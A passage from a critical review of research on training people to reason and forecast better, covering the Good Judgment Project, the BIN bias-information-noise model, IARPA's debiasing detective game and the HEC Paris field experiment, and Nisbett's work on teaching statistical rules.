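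### Practice, or just more updates

Chang and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of training to "targeted practice", the number of forecasts a person makes on each question. Trained people made more forecasts per question than untrained people every year. The gap was small in the first year (1.58 against 1.35) and large in the third (4.27 against 1.90). The extra forecasts accounted for part of the improvement in accuracy in those two years, but the analysis found no clear effect of this kind in the second and fourth years.

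The score covers every day that a question is open, so someone who updates their forecast when the news changes will do better without having become a better judge. Mellers and colleagues controlled for when people made their first forecast and how often they updated it, and training still improved accuracy in both of the years they studied. Trained people did not put in more time either. In the fourth year they reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their forecasts, compared with 4.1 hours for the untrained group, a difference that could be due to chance.

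Returning forecasters were no more accurate than newcomers, so experience alone did not clearly help. However, the comparison left out the best returning forecasters, because each year the project moved the top 2% of forecasters into teams of "superforecasters".

### Training compared with teamwork

Working in a team improved forecasts more than probability training did. In the first year, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks that a question was open, untrained people working alone had an average score of 0.40 (lower is better). The average was 0.36 for trained people working alone, 0.33 for untrained people in teams, and 0.30 for trained people in teams. The gap between training alone and teamwork alone was wider in the last week, when trained people working alone averaged 0.29 and untrained teams averaged 0.22.

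Team members could share news articles and criticise each other's reasoning, and the more comments they wrote, the more accurate they tended to be. Teams also received their own lesson, in which the researchers taught them to insist on good evidence, explain their forecasts and offer constructive criticism, warned them about groupthink, and told them to be actively open-minded. So "untrained" teams had received some training, arguably closer to AOT than the probability lesson was. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that advice from the effect of having teammates.

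### How the BIN model splits a gain in accuracy

A better Brier score doesn't show whether forecasts became less biased, better informed or less noisy. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model, BIN, to separate these three components. They explain the components with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who has seen neither toss should answer 25%.

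| What the forecaster does | Probabilities given | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | Always 25% | 0.375 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.25 |
| Sees the first toss, but thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 0% or 60% | 0.26 |
| Sees the first toss, and mistakes an unrelated toss for the second | 0% or 100% | 0.50 |

Seeing the first toss is information, because it makes the forecasts vary with the outcome. Believing in a 60% coin is bias, because it makes the forecasts too high on average. Relying on an unrelated toss is noise, because it makes the forecasts vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In this example the bias does little harm, but the noise does so much that the forecaster would have done better to see nothing and say 25% every time.

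Real events have no coins to inspect, so the model represents everything that bears on an event by a single hidden number, *Z\**. The event happens if *Z\** is above zero. Each forecaster has an impression of that number, *Z*, which may be wrong. The model then defines:

- bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z\**
- information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\** (how far they move together)
- noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

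The variance of *Z\** is set to 1, so information runs from 0 (none) to 1 (everything). The model assumes that forecasters turn their impressions into probabilities without realising that the impressions contain bias or noise, which they would correct for if they knew.

Nobody can tell from one bad forecast whether bias or noise caused it, but bias, information and noise have different effects across many forecasts on many questions. Bias shifts the average forecast away from how often events happen, information makes forecasts higher for events that do happen, and noise adds variation that does neither. Satopää and colleagues estimated all three by finding the values that best fitted the forecasts of the trained and untrained groups together.

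Finally, the researchers divide up the gain. They start with the untrained group's three values and calculate the expected Brier score under the model. They then replace the values one at a time with those of the trained group and record how much the expected score falls at each step. The size of each fall depends on the order of the replacements. Suppose an extremely noisy group with no information has an expected score of 1, and a second group has perfect information and no noise. If the noisy group is given perfect information first, its score stays at 1 because of the noise, so removing the noise afterwards accounts for the whole improvement. If the noise is removed first, the score falls to 0.5, and information accounts for the other 0.5. The researchers average over all possible orders, which in this case attributes 0.75 of the improvement to noise and 0.25 to information.

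### A lesson on bias that reduced noise

The next table shows the results for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. Each figure is a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

| Comparison by Satopää and colleagues | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for people in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
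| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

For people working alone, almost nine tenths of the gain from training came from less noise. Untrained forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and by the same method, eliminating that bias would have reduced their error score by about a third. But a lesson that stressed base rates barely affected the bias.

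In the tournament, noise reduced the typical volunteer's accuracy more than knowledge of world affairs improved it. Satopää and colleagues estimate that about 19% of these questions ended in a change from the status quo. Someone who had given every change a 19% chance would have averaged about 0.31, better than the 0.42 of untrained individuals and the 0.38 of trained ones. However, nobody knew that figure in advance, and a forecaster who always gives it cannot tell a likely coup from an unlikely one.

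Satopää and colleagues suspect that training gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean. A 95% chance implies odds of 19 to 1, while 90% implies only 9 to 1, and people who appreciate the difference should translate "very likely" into numbers more consistently. Starting from a base rate may also steady forecasts. The researchers had designed the lesson to reduce bias, and they admit that they came up with these explanations after seeing the results.

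However, this result depends partly on how bias is defined. In the model, "bias" means only that probabilities are too high or too low on average, and overconfidence counts as noise. A forecaster who says 95% when 80% is justified, and 5% when 20% is justified, has no bias in this sense. Individual biases also count as noise when they cancel out across the group. So the lesson may have reduced individual biases more than 0.8% implies.

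Anyone who judged this lesson by whether the average forecast moved in the right direction would have concluded that it hardly worked. The finding also matters for organisations that already combine many people's forecasts. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues later found, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. If averaging removes much of the same error as training, then training each forecaster may improve the combined forecast less than it improves the individual ones.

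### Better judgement or lower confidence

Since the model treats overconfidence as noise, a lesson that only made people more cautious might produce similar results. Mellers and colleagues provide some evidence against this. They split the Brier score differently, into calibration, resolution and a term for how variable the events were. Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. If a forecaster says 80% wherever she used to say 90%, and 70% wherever she used to say 80%, her calibration changes but her resolution does not, because she still sorts the events the same way.

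Training improved calibration in both years, and its effect on resolution was statistically clearer. The improvement in resolution is consistent with the finding that trained individuals had no more information than untrained ones, because removing noise also improves resolution. In the coin game, the forecaster who sees only the first toss separates the outcomes better than the one who is also misled by an unrelated toss. This improvement isn't conclusive evidence of better judgement, since trained people also updated more often and everyone chose which questions to answer.

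Lower confidence looks like a better explanation in a study of professionals. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian intelligence analysts before and after a commercial online course of three to four hours. The course gave them repeated quizzes with feedback and taught them to assume their answer was wrong and explain why. It also taught them to imagine choosing between two bets, one that pays if their answer is right and one that pays with a probability equal to their stated confidence. Someone who prefers the second bet has overstated their confidence.

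Kelly and Mandel tested the analysts with two kinds of task about the populations of large cities. In one, analysts gave a range that they were 90% sure contained a city's population. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and improved a great deal after it. In the other, they judged statements such as "New York-Newark, USA had a larger population than Tokyo, Japan in 2020" as true or false and said how confident they were. They were underconfident on this task before the course, and the course made them more so. Their accuracy was 80% before the course and 76% after it, a drop that could be due to chance.

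Averaged over both tasks, the analysts' overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points before the course to 1 after it. The final average was close to zero because opposite errors offset each other. The reported figures imply that after the course the analysts were still overconfident by at least 14 points on the ranges, and underconfident by at least 12 on the true-or-false questions.

Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course lowered analysts' confidence on both tasks without making them better at knowing when they were right. If that skill had improved, confidence should have risen on the task where it was too low. They also found that analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, because they do not report whether analysts became better at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones.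 The study also had no untrained group, so some of the change could have come from taking the test twice.

Trainers need to know whether people are overconfident or underconfident before trying to correct them. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasters were overconfident, so extra caution would have helped them. Kelly and Mandel cite earlier research on more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found that the analysts were underconfident. A course that lowers confidence could make those analysts' real forecasts less useful, even if it improved their scores on a quiz about city populations.

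### How far the tournament result carries

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes the volunteers as above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and they had signed up to spend months forecasting world events for very little money. People sent on a course by their employer may pay less attention, but they may also have more to learn, and Chang and colleagues found no consistent sign that more able people benefited more from training.

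The comparison group also received no lesson, rather than an irrelevant one, so some of the benefit could have come from feeling selected for special preparation. However, trained people did not spend more time on the task.

The questions were clearer than most that analysts or managers face. Each had a deadline and a definite answer, and someone else had already decided it was worth asking. Forecasters saw their scores and rankings and usually learned the outcome within months, whereas intelligence analysts seldom get prompt feedback, if they get any. Both the trained and untrained groups had these advantages, which therefore cannot explain the difference between the groups. But the training might not work without these advantages, because people who never learn how their forecasts turned out cannot tell whether they are applying base rates well.

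Even under these conditions, good habits sometimes made forecasts worse. For one question in 2011, forecasters had to predict whether there would be a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year.

The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for such events, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone. Sound reasoning led people towards the wrong answer, as it did with the football upsets in the study by Haran and colleagues.

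The tournament answers only part of Kahneman's objection that tests cue the people who take them. Participants forecast real events months after the lesson, a far more demanding test than a classroom quiz. But they knew that the project was scoring them, and every question appeared on a forecasting website where they had to enter a probability. That is a strong reminder to think about base rates and overconfidence. An official drafting a memo about a border dispute gets no such reminder and may not notice that the memo contains a forecast.

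## A detective game that teaches people to recognise bias

IARPA, which sponsored the forecasting tournament, also paid for video games through its Sirius programme to teach intelligence analysts to recognise and avoid biases. It asked the developers to find out whether the effect lasted. Researchers later used one of these games, a detective story called *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, as the training in an experiment designed to answer Kahneman's objection. People who had played it made a decision without any hint that they were being checked for bias.

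### Searching Terry Hughes's apartment

In the game described in *Missing* (Symborski, Barton and colleagues, 2014), the player is a neighbour of Terry Hughes, a sociable woman who has suddenly dropped out of contact. Her brother asks the player to look around her apartment for clues. The opening video hints at foul play, and the apartment contains three kinds of object to click on. A red smear on the refrigerator fits an abduction. A gap in a row of suitcases suggests that she packed and left. Dry cleaning on a door knob fits either explanation. The game tracks which objects the player examines, and someone who concentrates on the smear and ignores the suitcases shows signs of confirmation bias.

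Other scenes test the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. For example, the player watches Terry fidget in an elevator and then has to say whether she is a nervous person. Nobody tells players during the first episode that the game is about bias, so they have no reason to watch for it.

Each of the three episodes ends with a review. Experts define the biases in short videos, and players then rate how biased they were in each scene and how they compare with the average player. They do this before seeing any results, so the ratings measure their bias blind spot. The review then explains which of their choices showed bias and how they could have avoided it. It also gives a real example of the damage a bias can do, such as the mistaken conclusion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Finally, players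 solve practice problems and learn immediately whether they were right.

According to *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), the problems on confirmation bias come in three types. One is a card puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q". Suppose the rule is that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Many people turn over the A and the 4. The right cards are the A and the 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule, while nothing on the back of the 4 could.

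In the second type, a cake made with margarine, honey and brown flour has turned out well, and the player has to test whether the honey was responsible. The best test is to replace the honey with sugar and keep everything else the same. In the third, the player wants to know whether someone is an extravert, and learns to ask questions that would reveal an introvert. All of these teach people to look for evidence that would prove them wrong, which is a large part of AOT.

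### The game against a training film

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, compared the game with a 30-minute film about the same three biases. They randomly assigned 243 people in Pittsburgh to play the game, which took about an hour, or watch the film. Everyone took a test for the three biases before the training, immediately after it, and eight weeks later. Each test had different questions but was equally difficult.

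A second experiment, with 238 people and a follow-up after 12 weeks, tested a sequel about three other biases. Anchoring means relying too heavily on the first number one considers. Projection means assuming that other people think as one does. Representativeness means judging how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, while ignoring information such as base rates and sample sizes.

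The table shows how much each bias fell from its level before training, as a standardised effect size.

| Bias tested by Morewedge and colleagues | Game, at once | Game, 8 or 12 weeks later | Film, at once | Film, 8 or 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias blind spot | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fundamental attribution error | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
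| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Projection | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |

These figures compare the same people before and after training, so they aren't comparable with effect sizes that compare trained people with untrained ones. In percentage terms, the first game reduced the overall bias score by 46% immediately and by 35% after eight weeks. The second reduced it by 32% immediately and by 24% after 12 weeks. The films reduced it by 19% and 26% immediately, and by about 20% at both follow-ups.

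That is impressive retention for a single session. Players also improved on types of problem that the game had not taught. On confirmation bias, they improved about as much on three untaught types as on the three taught ones, and after eight weeks the gain on the untaught types was larger (0.65 against 0.24). But I would call this near transfer, because the untaught problems were still short questions on a test of bias, and players had already met problems of each type before the training.

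There are some reasons to discount the headline figures. A third of the overall score in the first experiment comes from the blind spot scale, which asks people how biased they think they are. Someone who has just spent an hour learning that everybody is biased can improve on that scale without making better decisions. About a fifth of the people who finished the first session did not complete the follow-up in time. Since everyone received some training, the experiments cannot show how much people would have improved just by taking the test again.

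An outside team from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and the research organisation MITRE also evaluated the first game, using a test that the game's designers had not written. Symborski and colleagues report that the game reduced bias by 25% among students and 27% among intelligence analysts, more than a film did in either group. The students who came back after eight weeks had kept almost all of the gain. The analysts seemed to lose more, but only 11 of the 29 who had played the game returned, far too few to tell. The outside test still makes it less likely that the first results depended on questions that happened to suit the game.

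### Is it the feedback?

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that the game worked better than the film because it gave people practice and personal feedback. The game also took twice as long, but the extra time is unlikely to be the main explanation. Half of the players in the first experiment stopped after the first of the three episodes, and they did not do clearly worse than those who finished.

Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020), in *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, tested the importance of personal feedback with 277 participants in Boston, divided into four groups. One group played the second game. Each person in another group watched one player's entire game live on a separate computer, seeing the player's mistakes and feedback but making no choices of their own. The players did not know that anyone was watching. A third group watched the film, and a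 fourth took a five-minute break instead of any training.

Watching someone play reduced bias more than the film did, and not clearly less than playing did (p = 0.07). It made no difference whether the player on the screen was good or bad at avoiding bias. This suggests that people can learn a lot from feedback on somebody else's errors, although players did better than observers on projection. But feedback may have had little to do with the improvement, because observers also saw the game's explanations and examples, which may simply have been better than the film's. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested people only immediately afterwards, so nobody knows whether the observers' improvement would have lasted.

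The earlier experiments had no group without training. In this one, taking the test twice without training reduced bias only a little (0.38, compared with 2.00 for players), and only on the representativeness questions. Practice therefore explains a small part of the second game's effect. It might help more with the different biases covered in the first game.

Recognising a bias was partly separate from avoiding it. In the Pittsburgh experiment on confirmation bias, people read short stories and had to name the bias in each. Scores rose from 35 to 69 out of 100 for people who watched the film and only from 36 to 59 for those who played the game, yet the players gave fewer biased answers. After eight weeks, both groups' naming scores had fallen to about 50. But Yoon and colleagues found that within each trained group, people who improved more at naming biases also tended to reduce their own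 bias more, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.42. Learning to spot biases may have helped them avoid bias, or people who paid more attention may have improved at both.

Yoon and colleagues then ran two online experiments to separate the effect of watching someone from that of reading an explanation. People guessed the weights of household objects such as a teapot, saw another person's guess, and could revise their own. After ten objects, some read why averaging the two guesses usually helps, some watched a five-minute recording of a person averaging guesses, some got both lessons, and some got neither. Each lesson led people to average more, and those who got both lessons averaged the most.

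Whether averaging improves accuracy depends on the other guess. In one of the experiments, the "other person" was really a formula:

advice = 2 × true weight − the participant's first guess

In that experiment, the researchers made the advice err by the same amount as the person's guess but in the opposite direction, with a little random variation. If an object weighs 4 pounds and someone guesses 6, the advice is about 2, and the average is close to the true weight. The lessons improved accuracy, but the researchers had designed the advice to reward averaging, and real advisers seldom err this way. These experiments are good evidence that people can learn a simple rule by watching, and weaker evidence that they judge better in ordinary conditions.

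### A race on a cold day

These results would not have troubled Kahneman much, since all the participants knew they were taking a test. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tried to remove that cue. Administrators at HEC Paris, a business school, offered graduate students a free session with the first game, which they said could improve "managerial decision-making ability". All but two of the 318 students volunteered. Each chose a session within a 20-day period and played for 80 to 100 minutes.

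The same students also had to solve a business case individually in one of their ordinary courses. The syllabus did not mention it, different staff ran it, and nobody connected it with the game. Some students did the case after their training session and others did it before. The researchers excluded 26 people who might have already known the case, which left 182 students who had been trained and 108 who had not yet been trained.

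In the case, the student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing would certainly cost a lot of money. Racing pays better unless the engine fails, which would be very expensive. The story resembles the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after launching in unusually cold weather.

One chart in the case plots past engine failures against temperature and shows no clear pattern on its own. A second chart, drawn to a different scale, shows the races in which no engine failed. Students must compare the two to see that failure is almost certain at a temperature as low as the one on race day. Someone who hopes to race can look at the first chart, decide that temperature doesn't matter, and never compare it with the second.

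Among the untrained students, 72.2% chose to race, which was the wrong decision. Among the trained students, 58.8% did.

### Why 29% became 19%

The gap is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained group's 72.2%. But *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, as first published, reported in both its abstract and its discussion that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option. The percentages in its results do not produce that figure. The abstract on the publisher's web page now gives 19%, but the abstract by Sellier and colleagues in the repository of City, University of London still gives 29%.

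The company that sells the game uses the lower figure. Its page, Creative Technologies' *MISSING*, advertises "a 19% improvement in real-world decision-making", which is a generous description of a relative change in one classroom exercise. The size of a relative change also depends on which outcome one counts. The same result can be described as a 48% increase in the share of students who made the right choice, from 27.8% to 41.2%.

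I find the absolute numbers more useful. If the training caused the whole difference, it changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight, and most trained students still got the case wrong. The estimate is also imprecise. With groups of this size, the usual margin of error means the difference could be anywhere from about 2 to about 25 percentage points.

### Did the better students train first?

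Sellier and colleagues let students pick their own training dates instead of randomly assigning them to train before or after the case, so those who signed up early may have been keener or more careful. The trained students did score higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers, averaging 2.44 out of 3 compared with 2.18 for the untrained students. The training may have caused that difference, or it may have existed beforehand.

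The researchers reply that the effect remained when they controlled for reflection scores, course grades, gender, work experience and command of English. They add that neither reflection scores nor grades predicted who chose to race, so the difference in reflection can't explain much of the result. These checks don't rule out some trait that the researchers did not measure, such as conscientiousness.

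Their second reply is that students who trained the day before the case should be much like students who trained the day after. If self-selection had produced the effect, it should shrink as the comparison narrows to people who trained close to the case date, but it grew.

| Students who trained within | Number of students | Untrained who chose to race | Trained who chose to race |
|---|---|---|---|
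| 3 days of the case | 94 | 72.7% | 48.0% |
| 2 days of the case | 75 | 76.0% | 48.0% |
| 1 day of the case | 50 | 85.7% | 50.0% |

This sensible check makes me more confident that the training did something. But each group contains the next, so the three rows are not separate pieces of evidence. The groups are also small. The reported percentages and test results imply that the last row compares 36 trained students with only 14 untrained ones, 12 of whom chose to race. If one of those 12 had withdrawn, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant by the same test. The researchers also didn't register their analysis in advance, so readers have to trust that they didn't choose these windows because they gave favourable results.

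The evidence that the effect lasted is weaker still. Sellier and colleagues point out that the 57 students who had trained 43 days or more before the case did not do clearly worse than those who had trained within 11 days of it (63.2% chose to race, against 56.8%). But 72.2% of the 108 untrained students chose to race, and a 9-point gap between groups of these sizes could easily be chance. The 57 students also seem to have met the case after all the training sessions had ended, so they would have had hardly any untrained classmates for a fair comparison.

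### Better reasoning or more caution

Students had to explain their choice in writing, and two raters who did not know which students had been trained counted the arguments. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did (an average of 1.45 versus 2.07), but not clearly more arguments against it (1.23 versus 1.08). Sellier and colleagues conclude that training worked by reducing one-sided thinking, though they admit that students may have decided first and found their reasons afterwards.

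This is the reverse of what Perkins found in his course on reasoning, where students kept their arguments for their own side and added arguments for the other. The game had taught people to look for evidence against a hypothesis, so one would expect trained students to give more arguments against racing. They did not pay more attention to temperature either, although it is the key to the case. If they had compared the two charts more often, they should have mentioned temperature more.

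A simpler explanation is that the game made people cautious. It is full of stories about people who acted on a hunch and regretted it, and withdrawing from the race is both the cautious choice and the right one. Trained students were also less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues answer that the effect of training remained when they controlled for confidence, but I don't think this rules out caution, because someone can feel sure that playing safe is best. A better test would add a second case in which the evidence, properly read, favours racing. If trained students chose to race more often than untrained students in that case, caution could not be the reason.

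### Does a class exercise count as the field?

Sellier and colleagues call their study a field experiment, and the term fits in one important respect. Students did not know that anyone was measuring their bias, and the case neither resembled the game nor reminded them of the training.

The case did contain other cues, though. Students given a business case know that there is a problem to solve and that the file contains the relevant facts. Having to justify the answer in writing also encourages reflection. Managers at work aren't given the second chart, and they also have bosses, deadlines and money at stake. The experiment shows that a lesson can carry over to an unfamiliar problem without a reminder, which is more than most studies of training have shown, but it doesn't show that the students went on to make better decisions at work.

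### Forty minutes with national risk analysts

More recently, some of the same researchers tested a shorter lesson on national risk analysts. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of experts who estimate the probability and impact of floods, pandemics, terrorism and other threats for the government of a European country, which the researchers agreed not to name. They recruited 71 analysts at a conference, and 56 completed the study, more than half of all such analysts in the country. They also recruited 118 master's students in risk-related programmes, of whom 116 finished.

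The training took about 40 minutes and consisted of a 15-minute lecture on biases followed by a group exercise. The exercise was the racing case that Sellier and colleagues had used as their hidden test. Before and after the training, everyone answered questions about confirmation bias, including card puzzles and problems like the one about the cake. Some of the questions, but not all, were about national risks.

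Confirmation bias fell by a similar amount in both groups, on both kinds of question. But even at their best, the analysts gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions, and the students to more than 45%. The analysts were less biased than the students from the start, and to the researchers' surprise this was also true outside their own field. Nearly half of the analysts already knew something about cognitive biases, compared with a tenth of the students, but prior knowledge did not predict who did better before the training.

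I would not put much weight on the improvement, because there was no untrained comparison group and people may have found the second test easier simply because they had just done the first. Half of each group took the two sets of questions in the opposite order, so the improvement can't be explained by one set being easier, but it could still come from practice. Yoon and colleagues found little benefit from practice in their experiment, but they were testing other biases. Heerma van Voss and colleagues also gave the second test straight after the lesson and did not measure whether anybody's risk estimates became more accurate. The study shows that busy experts will sit through such a lesson and probably learn something from it, but we still don't know whether governments would get better risk assessments.

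### Knowing that one is biased

The more important result concerns the bias blind spot, which is people's tendency to think they are less biased than average. Heerma van Voss and colleagues measured it by asking people how prone they and the average person were to various biases. Both groups had a blind spot, and the lesson reduced it only slightly. The size of a person's blind spot did not detectably correlate with their confirmation bias before or after training. The people whose blind spot shrank most also did not become less prone to confirmation bias than the rest.

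Some people who say they are less biased than average are right, but they still get a high blind spot score. If people judged their own bias fairly well, high scorers would tend to show less confirmation bias, whereas they would show more if the most biased people were the ones claiming to be least biased. There was no link in either direction, which suggests that what people say about their own bias is almost no guide to how biased they are. The confirmation bias questions were few and not very consistent with each other, so noise could have hidden a real correlation, but the estimates were close to zero in both groups.

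Simply warning people about bias has the same problem. *Mitigating Bias Blind Spot via a Serious Videogame*, a study of another game from the Sirius programme, explains that such warnings often fail because people look for signs of bias in their own minds and find none. Telling them to be fair can make them repeat their opinion more firmly, because they believe they already are being fair.

That game, MACBETH, casts the player as an analyst trying to stop terrorist attacks and takes away points for biased decisions. A bias is meant to be harder to deny when it has just lost the player the game. In three experiments with 1,949 people, players' blind spots shrank steadily over time, even though their ability to identify the blind spot in a story, which improved at first, had faded eight weeks later.

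This modesty may be useful in other ways, for example if it makes people more willing to accept advice or a second opinion. But the risk analyst study gives no reason to expect that it makes them less biased. The blind spot also showed the most lasting improvement of the three biases in the first detective game, so a trainer who relied on the blind spot scale could report a great success even if people tested their ideas as badly as before.

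This counts against lessons that mainly aim to get people to admit they are biased, and against methods that tell people to notice and correct their own biases, which they mostly can't do. The card puzzle and the cake teach people to ask what evidence would show that an explanation is wrong, and then to look for it. This is more usable because people can do it every time they test an explanation, even when they feel perfectly objective.

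## Teaching statistical rules for everyday reasoning

A rule for testing ideas is only worth teaching if people can use it on problems that look nothing like those in the lesson. The psychologist Richard Nisbett spent much of the 1980s investigating whether people can do this with statistical rules. Most psychologists expected that they couldn't. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett (1988), in *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, trace that pessimism partly to Edward Thorndike, whose experiments in the early 1900s found little transfer even between very similar tasks. For example, practice at estimating the areas of rectangles of one size and shape did little to improve people's estimates for other rectangles.

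Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) argued in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people already use rough versions of statistical rules, especially when chance plays an obvious part in events. This gave Nisbett some reason to expect training to help, since a teacher might only have to sharpen a rule that students half know. Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) concluded in *Teaching reasoning* that even brief formal training in such rules may improve everyday reasoning.

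### The law of large numbers

The rule they studied most was the law of large numbers, which states that the larger a random sample is, the closer it is likely to be to the population it came from. Suppose 70% of the gumballs in an urn are blue. The typical error (strictly, the standard deviation) in the share of blue gumballs in a random sample is

typical error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the true share and *n* is the number of gumballs drawn. A single gumball gives a typical error of 46 percentage points, four gumballs give 23, and 25 give 9. Halving the error takes four times as many gumballs.

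Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, used such an urn to teach the rule and then gave participants everyday problems. In one, a traveller called Keith finds two slot machines at a gas station in Nevada. An old man who has played them for years tells him the left machine gives an even chance of winning and the right one is fixed to make players lose. Keith plays each for a couple of minutes, loses on the left, wins on the right, and decides the old man was wrong.

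One weak answer was that Keith had reasoned badly if the man's information was accurate, but that the man might have been deceiving him. A strong answer was that Keith was relying on a handful of plays, while the old man drew on years of them. Fong and colleagues gave partial credit for vague references to luck.

The weak answer isn't foolish, since strangers in gas stations do sometimes lie. The scoring measured whether people used the rule, which is related to judging well but not the same.

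### Teaching by rule, by example or by both

The first experiment included 229 adults and 118 high-school students from the New Jersey suburbs. Most of the adults were women without full-time jobs outside the home. Fong and colleagues randomly assigned small groups of participants to one of five conditions. Some read about the rule and watched a demonstration with the urn. Others read three worked examples, and others got both, in a session of about 25 minutes. A fourth set received only a one-sentence definition and a brief example, and a fifth received no training.

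Everyone then wrote answers to 15 problems where the rule applied. The last column below is the product of the two before it and shows the share of all answers that used statistics well.

| Teaching | People | Answers that used statistics | Share of those that were good | Good statistical answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 | 42% | 54% | 23% |
| One-sentence reminder | 73 | 44% | 58% | 25% |
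| Examples | 69 | 54% | 66% | 35% |
| Rule | 69 | 56% | 67% | 37% |
| Rule and examples | 68 | 64% | 71% | 46% |

Doubling the share of good answers is a large gain for 25 minutes of teaching, although even the best-taught group gave a good statistical answer less than half the time. The instructions also told trained people that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. That hint alone can't explain the gain, because people who got only the hint did no better than people who got neither the hint nor the training. But the training might have helped less without the hint, which this experiment did not test.

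The gain carried over to kinds of problem the training had not covered. All the worked examples concerned objectively measurable things, such as lawyers' success in court, yet they helped just as much with personal impressions, such as which college a student would like. In a second experiment, with 166 students at the University of Michigan, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the examples. Trained students used statistics in 72% to 81% of their answers, compared with 53% for the untrained group, and they did about as well on other kinds of problem as on the kind they had practised.

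Fong and colleagues also checked whether training led people to object to small samples even where the objection didn't apply. Seven problems gave people a chance to make this mistake. On three of them, about 16% of trained people and 10% of untrained people made it. On the other four, training made no visible difference.

One of the worked examples has a more serious problem. A student finds that 68% of 110 baseball players improved after getting married, and the model answer presents this as strong evidence that marriage is good for players. But players may marry at an age when they are still improving, and the student never compared them with unmarried players. A larger sample reduces noise but doesn't correct a biased comparison. Anyone who learned this example thoroughly would have become more confident in a conclusion that the evidence did not support.

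### Noticing that chance is involved

People used statistics on 75% of the problems that obviously involved chance, but on only 33% of those about personal impressions. When they used statistics, their answers were about equally good on both kinds of problem. The main difficulty seems to be noticing that a statistical rule applies, and Kahneman doubted that training could help with this step.

In another of the experiments, one version of a story describes a businesswoman who returns to restaurants where her first meal was excellent and is usually disappointed. The statistical explanation is that few restaurants serve only excellent meals, so she was probably lucky the first time. Among college students who had never taken statistics, 5% gave this kind of explanation, compared with 80% of the technical staff at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates.

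In the other version, a businessman in Japan cannot read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it. This cue raised the share of untrained students who gave statistical answers to 50%. It did not improve the quality of those answers, only 10% of which were good, compared with almost 80% of the scientists' answers. It seems that a cue can prompt people to use whatever version of the rule they have, and that teaching gives them a better one. However, Fong and colleagues warn that the scientists probably differed from the students in ability as well as training.

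### A telephone survey about sport

Fong and colleagues disguised a statistics test as an opinion poll to find out whether students would use statistics when nothing reminded them of their course. They randomly selected men from an introductory statistics course at Michigan and telephoned half in the first week of term and half in the last. The interviewer said she was conducting a campus survey about sport and began with real opinion questions, such as what colleges should do about recruiting violations. None of the 193 students voiced any suspicion.

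One question was why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. A typical answer was that he stops trying so hard. The statistical answer is that anyone who wins such an award has probably had an unusually good year, partly through luck, and is unlikely to be as lucky the next year. The share of students who gave a statistical answer rose from 16% at the start of the course to 37% at the end.

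Another question was why the best batting average (the share of a player's turns at bat that produce a hit) is about .450 after two weeks, when nobody has ever kept that up for a season. Suppose 200 players would each get a hit 30% of the time in the long run. After 50 turns at bat, about two of them would have an average of .450 or more by luck. After 500 turns, almost certainly none would. The share of answers that were statistical rose from 50% to 70%.

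The quality of these answers improved too, though the change on the rookie question could be due to chance. Good statistical answers rose from about 2% to 14% of all answers on the rookie question, and from 12% to 35% on the batting question.

This is better evidence than the motor racing case at HEC Paris in one respect, because students were randomly assigned to take the test before or after the course. But no comparison group took a different course, so a term at university could explain part of the gain. Fong and colleagues also left out men who said they knew little about sport, and people may find it easier to think statistically about subjects they know well.

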